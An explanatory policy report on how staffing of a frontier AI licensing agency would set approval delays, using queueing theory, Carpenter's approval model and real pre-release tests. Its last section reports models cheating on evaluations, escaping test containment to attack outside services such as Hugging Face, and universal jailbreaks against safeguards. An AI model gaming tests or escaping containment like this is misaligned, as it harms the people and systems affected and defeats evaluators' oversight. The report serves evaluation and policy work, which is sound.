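# How regulator staffing and evaluation capacity would set the pace of frontier AI approvals

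## What a licensing agency for frontier AI would have to do

Under proposals for frontier AI licensing, a company would need a government's permission before it could train, use or release one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make these frontier models. The licensing agency would have to examine each model first, so it would need evaluators, who are technical specialists that test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and check its safeguards. The number of evaluators, the length of the queue and the agency's budget would all affect how quickly it could approve a new model. The United States has no such licensing law as of December 2026. Three bills in Congress would move towards one, and the Trump administration has already held back two companies' models without such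 a law.

Governments also have looser ways of supervising AI than licensing. In voluntary testing, a company lets government specialists try a model before release and remains free to ignore what they find. The main American office for this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

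Disclosure laws go a little further. They require a company to publish documents about how it handles risks and to report serious incidents, but not to get anyone's approval. California has such a law, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) observes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with it by publishing a barebones, general account. An Illinois law also requires the AI company to hire and pay an outside auditor.

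Under after-the-fact enforcement, a company can release a model when it likes, and the government can step in if something goes wrong, with a fine, a lawsuit or an order to switch the model off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

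Under any of these arrangements, an understaffed office tests fewer models, reads fewer reports or brings fewer cases, but the company's release date doesn't change. Under licensing, by contrast, the company cannot release its model until the agency has acted, so the release date depends partly on how fast the agency works.

Some proposals are borderline cases of licensing. According to a summary by the software vendor ObjectSecurity, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would forbid developers to deploy certain high-compute systems unless they complied with a Department of Energy testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The condition is that the developer cooperates, so whether the Act worked like a licensing scheme would depend largely on whether a developer still waiting for its test slot counted as having complied.

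### One application, step by step

No American agency has yet run a statutory licensing procedure for a frontier model, so this outline draws on licensing in other fields. Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to sell it.

A licensing agency would first have to determine whether the law covers the model. A threshold based on computing power is easier to administer than one based on capabilities, because the company can count the training operations itself. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A capability threshold requires testers before any company has applied. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026),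 uses a threshold based on cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it using classified benchmarks.

The company submits its application with its own test results, a description of its safeguards and a plan for who will get access. An official then checks that the file is complete. This check is mostly clerical, but it can affect delay because any statutory deadline commonly starts to run only once the agency has accepted the file. An agency short of reviewers can return an application for a missing item and gain weeks that don't appear in its statistics.

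Next, the evaluators need access to the model. An unreleased frontier model is among the most valuable things its maker owns, and the executive order makes government access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The evaluators must therefore be vetted and work on secure machines, and an agency cannot borrow such people at a week's notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in research centres that already work for the Defense Department, because they have the secure facilities and technical staff. The paper acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but describes this burden as manageable.

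The agency would then have to test the model, which would probably take most of the expert hours. Different tests need different expertise. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for AI rules, published in October, calls for "continuous" testing by government and outside groups. An aide told Roll Call that tests on biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might know more about AI agents that deceive their operators or escape a test environment (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Total headcount can therefore be a misleading measure of an agency's capacity. If only one of its thirty evaluators understands virology, every model that is good at biology has to wait for that person.

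The evaluators also have to examine the safeguards that keep a dangerous capability from causing harm. They check whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether a persistent user can persuade it to comply, and whether a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. When they find a weakness, the company fixes it and the evaluators test again, so the same staff may review one application two or three times.

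Finally, an official with legal authority grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. A refusal needs written reasons that will stand up in court, which takes lawyers as well as evaluators. If the company appeals, the people who ran the tests have to explain and defend them instead of testing the next model. An applicant can also sue over delay, and American administrative law allows a judge to order a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but such an order does not give the agency more staff.

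### What a licence could gate

A law could require this procedure before a company starts a training run, before it uses the finished model internally, or before it releases the model to the public. The choice affects how many applications the agency receives and when.

A company would need a training licence first, before there is any model to test. Reviewers would have to judge how much computing power the company plans to use, how it will guard the resulting model, and how its previous model behaved. A high threshold would keep applications few, but the number would also depend heavily on what counts as a training run. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes any later "substantial modification" as well as the original training. If a training licence used the same terms, a company that modified an existing model might have to apply again. Waiting for approval would be costly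 because expensive chips would sit idle, and it would also delay everything after the training run.

A company would need a licence for internal use when training ends, or sooner if staff want to try half-trained versions. This licence would probably bring in the most applications, because companies build versions that they use themselves and never sell. It would also affect the pace of AI research most directly, because companies use their newest models to help build the next ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They complained that the companies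 had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A licence for public release alone would not cover such models until the company released them.

A licence for public release would be required last and would probably produce the fewest applications. It would suit evaluators because they would get a nearly final model with its safeguards in place. Applications might still arrive in clumps if rivals time their releases against one another, and the law would have to specify which updates to a released model need a new licence. While an application waits, the company loses sales but can keep using the model internally. A shortage of evaluators at an agency that licensed only releases would therefore slow public access to frontier AI much more than it would slow its development.

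### If the agency has not decided in time

An agency short of staff will sometimes not have reached a decision by the day a company wants to proceed. The effect of the shortage depends on the default on silence, which is the legal rule for what happens when the agency has not decided.

| If the agency has not decided in time, the company | Effect of a staff shortage |
|---|---|
| must wait | It delays the applicant. The check stays in force. |
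| may go ahead | It removes the check. The model proceeds on schedule, tested or not. |

Legislators often add a shot clock, a legal deadline by which the agency must decide. If the law attaches no consequence to missing the deadline, the applicant has to keep waiting. If the law also provides for deemed approval, the application is treated as granted once the deadline passes without a decision. Cutting the agency's budget would then help companies in a hurry, whereas the same cut would help people who want AI to slow down if applicants had to wait for a decision.

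If an agency only has the power to block a model, the model ships unless an official acts, so the system works like the table's lower row, whatever the statute calls it. The voluntary review under the June executive order works the same way. Participating companies give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners" (outside organisations that get it early), and the order does not delay the release any further. Evaluators who needed 45 days would still be testing when the first partners got access.

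The length of that window was disputed. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. If the company may go ahead when the window ends, the number of days limits how much testing is possible, and the number of evaluators determines how much of it gets done.

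### The position in December 2026

The executive order creates no licence, and its third section rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also provides no new money, so agencies must carry it out with the funds Congress has given them. The administration settled the details of the voluntary framework in August, but CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published them. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

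Ten days after the order, the government did something much closer to licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The controls also covered Mythos, Anthropic's other leading model, and access to both returned on 1 July. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Bullock called the June decision a "de facto licensing regime", imposed abruptly and without due process for the company. An October analysis in Lawfare, which first published Bullock's article, applied much the same label to the system that had developed since.

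Evaluators had little to do with the outcome, which came from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, Transformer reported. The models were off the market for nearly three weeks, and doubling CAISI's size would probably not have changed that. Staffing can set the pace of approvals only where the law makes the decision conditional on the evaluators' work.

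*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, though they differ in how far they go. The comparison includes no review deadline, staff number or budget for any of the three, so a reader has to infer the demand for evaluators from who would do the testing.

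Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service, is the full licensing bill. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would have a large part in the testing. An application might then wait twice, once for a private tester and once for an official's decision.

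The FRONTIER Act started as a bill about disclosure and audits. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the July announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists model cards (documents on a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the size of the developer. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The revised version also relies on private verifiers, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill's parent, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, against about $15 million this year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Under the draft, much of CAISI's work would have been to license and supervise the auditors, which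 needs different staff from testing models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would probably need the most government evaluators. It would place them inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which someone would have to measure. The sponsors' earlier announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promised civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

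That emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the draft's other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is moving. But an agency that had to recruit evaluators for several companies at once might find 18 months rather short. Bullock argues that the government cannot realistically build this kind of expertise in days or even months, so it should start hiring and learning well before it needs that expertise.

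## How staff numbers determine waiting times

A licensing agency can decide how many evaluators to hire but not when companies apply. If it hires just enough people for an average year, applicants will still face long waits, because some months bring several applications and others bring none. The agency can calculate the length of these waits using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang developed it in the early twentieth century to plan Copenhagen's telephone exchange, and his formulas also apply to AI models waiting for a team of evaluators.

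### The formulas

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of applications the agency receives in a year. The service rate, r, is the number of reviews one team could finish in a year if it were never idle. An agency with c teams therefore has a capacity of c × r reviews a year. Its utilisation, ρ, is the share of that capacity that incoming applications use up:

ρ = λ / (c × r)

Little's law, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the backlog to the time an application takes:

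L = λ × W

Under Little's law, an agency's average backlog equals the rate at which applications arrive multiplied by the average time from filing to decision. The backlog includes applications under review as well as those still waiting. If an agency receives 20 applications a year and usually has five undecided, an application takes three months on average. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and any order of review, provided the backlog isn't growing steadily. Outsiders can therefore estimate an agency's average decision time from the number of applications it receives and the number pending, which it may already publish.

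Little's law doesn't give the wait for a particular number of staff. For that, Erlang's formula needs two assumptions. Applications arrive at random, independently of one another. Review times also vary at random, so that most reviews are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. All applicants join a single queue, and the next free team takes whichever has waited longest. The probability that a new applicant has to wait at all is then

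C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + B)

where a = λ/r is the average number of busy teams and B = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ)). This is the Erlang C formula. The mean wait before a review starts follows from it:

mean wait = C / (c × r − λ)

The denominator of that fraction is the agency's spare capacity. As the rate of new applications nears the agency's total capacity, spare capacity approaches zero and the wait becomes very long.

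### Two teams and a rising workload

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has two review teams and each takes four weeks per review on average. Each team can do 13 reviews a year, so the agency can do 26.

| Applications a year | Teams | Utilisation | Applicants who have to wait | Mean wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 38% | 21% | 0.7 weeks |
| 20 | 2 | 77% | 67% | 5.8 weeks |
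| 24 | 2 | 92% | 89% | 23 weeks |
| 24 | 3 | 62% | 37% | 1.3 weeks |
| 30 | 2 | 115% | nearly all | grows without limit |

With 24 applications a year and two teams, a is 24/13, or about 1.85, and B is about 22.2. C is therefore 22.2 / (1 + 1.85 + 22.2), or about 0.89. The teams can complete two more reviews a year than they receive applications, so the mean wait is 0.89/2 of a year, or 23 weeks. By Little's law, about eleven applications are waiting on average, in addition to those under review.

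Doubling the applications from 10 to 20 makes the wait about eight times as long, and adding four more quadruples it. This happens because a team that has nothing to do in March cannot save that time for a rush in June. With 24 applications and a capacity of 26, the agency has very little spare capacity to clear the backlog from one rush before the next arrives.

Adding a third team cuts the average wait from 23 weeks to 1.3. It also leaves each team idle for more than a third of the year, which a budget office may well regard as waste. If a budget cut reduces an agency from three teams to two, it still has enough staff to review every application it receives, but the average wait eventually rises from 1.3 weeks to 23.

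Waits would vary widely between applicants. With 24 applications a year and two teams, about one in nine would start review immediately, while about one in eight would wait more than a year. The 23-week figure is a long-run average, and an agency that opened with an empty queue would take years to get near it. With 30 applications a year, the backlog would grow by about four applications annually, adding about eight weeks to the wait each year. In the first year or two, officials might have trouble telling whether an agency is slightly below or slightly above capacity.

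These results depend on how much the review times vary. If every review took exactly four weeks, the wait at 24 applications would fall by half, to between 11 and 12 weeks. If the applications also arrived at even intervals, nobody would wait. Neither condition is likely for AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should in theory take about a day, but that faulty tasks and broken infrastructure often force restarts.

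The example also assumes that either team can review any application. If one team handled only models that needed biology tests and the other only models that needed hacking tests, and each received 12 applications a year, the mean wait would double to 48 weeks. One team would sometimes sit idle while applications piled up for the other. An agency that employs narrow specialists therefore needs more people to review the same number of applications just as quickly.

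### A few companies that apply again and again

Erlang's formula assumes that new applications keep arriving however long the queue gets. A frontier AI licensing agency would have only a handful of applicants, and a company with one model waiting might not submit another until the agency had cleared the first. Queueing theorists call this a finite-source queue.

In another example, six companies each file a new application 13 weeks, on average, after their last clearance. If reviews took no time, the companies would file a total of 24 applications a year. With two teams and four-week reviews, the mean wait is 1.1 weeks, compared with 23 weeks in the earlier example. An applicant can have at most five others ahead of it, and even then its review starts after about eight weeks on average.

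The agency still slows these companies down. Each spends about five weeks of every cycle in the queue or under review, so together they file about 17 applications a year instead of 24. This reduces the number of new models by more than a quarter, but someone who looked only at waiting times would conclude that the agency was causing almost no delay.

The ceiling disappears if companies can have many applications open at once. This could happen if a company submits several versions of a model together, or if the law requires a new licence for each substantial modification. The queue would then behave more like the one Erlang modelled.

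Waits are longer when companies apply at the same time. If the 24 applications in the main example came in 12 pairs, because rival companies hurried to match each other, the mean wait with the same two teams would rise from 23 weeks to about 36.

### Delays and limits on the rate

A delay can leave the pace of new releases unchanged. If every new model reaches the public 23 weeks late, the public still gets as many new models a year as before, with the same improvement from one to the next. An agency that receives 24 applications and can review 26 has this effect in the long run, because it approves models as fast as companies submit them.

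If an agency receives 30 applications a year and can review only 26, the public gets at most 26 new models a year, and releases fall further behind the companies' plans each year.

How much a 23-week shift matters depends on how fast models improve. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A wait of 23 weeks is 5.3 months, or about one and a half doublings. If a company's newest model had a horizon of 27 hours, the highest that METR reported for a public model, its model at the front of the queue would have a horizon of about 10 hours. That horizon would be about 23% shorter than the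 newest model's after a wait of 5.8 weeks, and about 6% shorter after a wait of 1.3 weeks.

The size of this gap depends only on the doubling time, which is the more reliable part of METR's work. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, and at that rate the 27 hours would shrink to about 11 or 12. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in human completion times for each task, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

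A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI performance in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a 23-week wait would keep less practical ability from the public than METR's doubling time suggests.

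A limit on the number of approvals might also slow progress less than it seems, because companies choose what to submit. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow roughly tenfold each year. A company limited to two approvals a year could skip its minor versions and submit two models, each with about three times the time horizon of the last. The public would see fewer, larger jumps, and evaluators would have to assess a bigger change each time.

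An approval delay slows development as well as release if it applies to internal use. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which in turn produces better models. If a licence for internal use takes 23 weeks, researchers spend those weeks working with an older model. This happens with every new generation, so the delay slows progress as well as postponing it.

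The main evidence on the size of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments may yet limit the feedback loop, in which case working with an older model would set researchers back less.

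Even a licence that covered only public release could slow development. A company might wait for clearance before starting its next project, like the six companies above, or it might need the revenue from each model to pay for the next training run.

### When to stop testing

The queue formulas take the length of a review as given, but evaluators have to decide when they have tested enough. In *Protection without Capture*, the political scientist Carpenter (2004) treats product approval as a decision about when to stop gathering information. His main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve every prescription drug before a company can sell it.

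Carpenter's regulator does not know how dangerous a product is. It watches a series of tests and adds up the harm they reveal:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

X(t) is the total harm observed by time t, μ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the amount of noise. The regulator starts with an expectation based on similar products, whose dangers vary around an average with variance s. It updates its estimate as results come in. Its remaining uncertainty at time t is

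S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Each further week of testing reduces this uncertainty by less than the week before. If the first four weeks halve it, the next halving takes eight more weeks and the one after that takes sixteen.

Approval brings the regulator a benefit, A, which is larger when many well-organised people want the product and have no alternative. Approving a dangerous product damages the regulator's reputation, and Carpenter assumes that a later recall cannot repair the damage. An AI agency would often face a similar problem, because it could order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers but could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

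A simple cost-benefit test would approve the product as soon as its estimated danger fell below δA, where δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. Carpenter shows that the regulator does better to wait until the estimate falls to a lower barrier:

η(t) = δA − (S(t)² / 2σ²) × F″

F is the value of having the application still open, and F″ is its curvature with respect to the estimated danger. The whole term after the minus sign is the value of waiting for more information. It is large at first, so only very reassuring results can justify an early approval. As the uncertainty shrinks, the barrier rises towards δA.

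In Carpenter's model, approvals almost never happen at the very start of a review, and a larger benefit from approval shortens the review. Some products never get approved because their estimated danger never falls to the barrier, even though the regulator has no power to reject anything. This resembles the FDA's practice of calling a drug "not approvable" while leaving the company free to submit more data.

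Companies that have applied many times also get faster approvals. The regulator already knows something about how carefully they work, so it begins with less uncertainty. Carpenter shows that a familiar company with a somewhat poor safety record can even win approval faster than an unknown one with an identical product. In AI, this would favour OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over a newcomer, even without lobbying or favouritism. Staff carry much of that knowledge in their heads, so the agency loses it when they leave. Carpenter suggests that high turnover might increase the advantage of large companies, because their public reputations could partly replace the lost knowledge.

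Carpenter's regulator has a decent idea of how dangerous a typical product is, but a new AI agency might not. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?*, a 2026 paper on approval decisions, studies decision makers who lack this prior information. If they only guard against the worst possible outcome, their best rule is never to approve anything. In the paper, they instead minimise the largest possible regret, which counts the loss from rejecting something beneficial as well as from approving something harmful. They can also collect more evidence before deciding, at a fixed cost. That cost would be high for an agency short of evaluators, which would favour deciding on less evidence.

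### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by approving a bad product, or by rejecting or delaying a good one. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, discusses the equivalent errors in clinical trials. A type I error is concluding that a treatment works when it doesn't, and a type II error is missing one that does. Researchers commonly allow a 5% chance of a type I error and a 10% or 20% chance of a type II error. Grieve calls these values arbitrary because they ignore how serious each error is. He adds that limited resources force a trade-off between the two errors.

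A short calculation shows how staff cuts could affect this trade-off. Suppose an agency's tests give a 5% chance of passing a model that is just bad enough to fail and a 10% chance of failing one that is good enough to pass. The agency then halves the number of test runs. If it keeps the first figure at 5%, the second rises to about 34%. If it keeps the second at 10%, the first rises to about 22%. It can choose which error to increase, but it cannot hold both at their old levels with half the evidence. (The calculation assumes a standard statistical test with normally distributed results.)

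Companies will notice which error the agency has chosen to accept. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, a 2022 paper on regulators and profit-seeking applicants, warns that if a company can profit by submitting a product it knows is poor, the regulator may be overrun with low-value applications. Carpenter makes the related point that if high standards kept every bad product away, the regulator would be tempted to approve everything immediately, and companies would start submitting bad products again. An agency therefore cannot relax its reviews just because recent applications have been good.

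Carpenter doubts that drug companies would flood the FDA with frivolous applications, because drugs are expensive to develop. The first version of a frontier model is also expensive, but a modified version can be cheap. And by the time a company applies for a release licence, it has already spent the training money, so it has little to lose by submitting a model with doubtful safeguards.

### What workload and deadlines would change

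Carpenter's equations contain no term for workload, but the effect of a heavier workload can be derived from them. If each application gets half as many evaluator hours a week, evidence accumulates half as fast, and σ² doubles. The agency then needs twice as many weeks to become equally certain. However, it also learns less from each week of waiting, so its best policy is to accept somewhat weaker evidence. Reviews could get longer or shorter depending on which effect is larger. An agency that could learn nothing would have no reason to wait, so it would approve each product immediately or never.

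In Carpenter's model, the regulator reviews one product at a time and never runs out of reviewers. In a real agency, an extra week spent on one application also delays every application behind it. If the delayed companies and their customers complain loudly enough, the political benefit of approval rises, which leads to earlier approvals in the model. If the agency cares more about its reputation for safety, it may let the queue grow. The theory is therefore consistent with an overloaded agency becoming slower, less strict, or both.

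When a deadline arrives, the agency can no longer wait for more testing. It can only compare the product's estimated danger with δA, and the extra margin that justified further testing no longer matters. The agency therefore approves some products it would have preferred to study for longer and rejects others that more testing might have cleared. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, a 2017 paper on when to stop a trial, likewise concludes that when a regulator would ideally collect more data but has to decide immediately, its best choice is sometimes to approve and sometimes to reject.

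With a deadline, an agency would probably make many of its decisions shortly before time ran out, and more of them would be wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals. A short-staffed agency would have less evidence by then, so it would make more errors. If the law treats a product as approved once the deadline passes, the agency also needs enough staff to write a defensible refusal of each doubtful product in time.

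### What an overloaded agency can do

An agency with more applications than it can comfortably handle can keep its standards and make applicants wait. With two teams and 24 applications a year, they wait an average of 23 weeks. The agency can do this only where the law requires applicants to wait for a decision.

Dropping tests is tempting because it greatly shortens the wait. If the two teams drop a quarter of their tests and cut each review from four weeks to three, capacity rises from 26 reviews a year to about 35, and the mean wait falls from 23 weeks to 2.8. Managers see the shorter wait immediately, but the extra errors may take a long time to appear and may never be traced to the missing tests.

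Triage means giving the most attention to the applications that seem most dangerous. If the agency exempted a quarter of its applications, such as minor updates to approved models, and fully reviewed the rest, the mean wait would fall to 3.7 weeks. Moving urgent cases to the front would not shorten the average wait if urgent and other reviews took equally long, because the other applicants would wait longer. METR already practises a form of triage, skipping some releases because its capacity is limited and tending to prioritise evaluations that help assess the risks of models acting autonomously. At one point in 2026, its list of recent models without a time-horizon measurement included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A licensing agency would have to decide which models to exempt before testing them, so it might exempt an update that had made a model much more dangerous.

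Rejecting doubtful applications quickly frees evaluators only if the applicants don't reapply. Carpenter cites an estimate from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that the FDA rejected 40% to 50% of new drug applications, and those companies could reapply with more data. In the two-team example, if one in ten of the 24 applications returned for a second full review, the agency would have 26.4 reviews to do each year but capacity for only 26, so the backlog would grow without limit. Rejection saves more time if the company has to fix the problem and the second review covers only the fix.

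The agency can also delegate testing to private assessors or accept the companies' own results. A private team that worked as well as the agency's two would reduce the mean wait to 1.3 weeks, just as a third government team would. The agency would still need people to check the private team's work. If the private assessors hired their staff from the agency, as they might where few people have the necessary skills, the total number of evaluators would not rise.

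## How long government tests of new AI models take

The queueing examples assumed that one team takes four weeks to review a model. In real tests, outside evaluators have had from less than a week to a little over a month with a model before its release, and occasionally longer. Governments and companies often publish what the evaluators tested and found, but rarely how many people or hours the work took, so readers have to estimate the labour from the tasks the evaluators describe.

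### How long testers have had

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, has tested models before release since the winter of 2023–24. In late 2024, UK AISI and what is now CAISI published separate joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

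This testing is voluntary, so the companies decide how long it lasts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers' time with a model ranged from none before release to more than 20 business days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

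OpenAI has allowed more time in several cases. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. In May, UK AISI had begun attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and another OpenAI product, and it met with OpenAI roughly once a week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). On 3 June 2026, four private red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, got access to GPT-5.6. That was 36 days before OpenAI published its account of the model's safety testing, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July.

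The system card also describes in unusual detail who tested what. Outside testers worked mostly on Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Several testers could read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

| Tester of GPT-5.6 | Risks covered | Form of access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking, sabotage of safety research, evading monitors, weak safeguards | Model with full chain of thought; inside view of the safeguards |
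| METR | Autonomous software and research work | Final model and a version without guardrails, both through OpenAI's servers; raw chain of thought |
| SecureBio | Biology | Two pre-release versions and one without guardrails; content filters off |
| Irregular | Hacking | Model running in Irregular's own software |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Model and related pre-release versions |
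| Four private red teams | Jailbreaks (ways to get round the safeguards) | Special connection showing how the safeguards reached each decision |

A licensing agency would have to cover all these areas itself or rely on some of the same outside groups.

Testers left work undone even with this much access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it tried to find out whether the model would do better in different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. METR never finished the comparison because infrastructure problems kept it from running every scaffold on the same tasks. It also decided not to assess whether the model might sabotage its own developer, because a convincing answer could have required much closer work with OpenAI. The evaluation's scope excluded misuse, weapons and persuasion. In the GPT-5.6 tests, Irregular ran slightly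 different numbers of challenges on different models because it didn't always have the devices, and UK AISI warned that its sabotage tests covered a limited range of scenarios.

### What the work consists of

An agency has to build tests before it can evaluate models. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2026 that a fully equipped CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year on building tests and writing standards, and $13.7 million a year on running tests and monitoring AI developments. IFP expects a finished test to run for many years before it needs a major update, which would free the people who built it for other work.

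Recent experience suggests that many tests stop being useful much sooner. When OpenAI's models could solve nearly all of the company's original hacking challenges, it picked 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3 Codex rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7% on those. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a replacement from 20 newer vulnerabilities. Updating a test can also make it harder to compare new models with older ones. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

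Setting up access takes lawyers to negotiate confidentiality and engineers to connect the evaluators' software to the company's model. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a setup guide for its coding software. The engineers also have to keep the model contained, which became harder in 2026. During UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes two worse cases. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. A mistake during testing by Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and attack an outside service. After an incident of its own, UK AISI described new security measures in October and said that more work remained.

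Evaluators then have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model can fail a task because its scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and work through a task) is poor or it runs out of computing power. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt at METR's 170 tasks, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Computers do the runs, but experienced people have to choose the setup and notice when a poor score understates the model's ability.

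They find this out largely by reading transcripts of what the model did. METR used an AI monitor to search 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating, and its staff changed the score by hand where the cheating was clear. The staff also read many failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving those tasks out raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

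How METR treated cheating mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. UK AISI has found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so a licensing agency would face the same problem regularly.

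Checking safeguards depends heavily on skilled attackers. MLex reported in December 2025 that breaking models' safeguards took UK AISI's testers 40 times longer than two years earlier. In every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which work on many different forbidden requests, and it often needed only hours to develop them.

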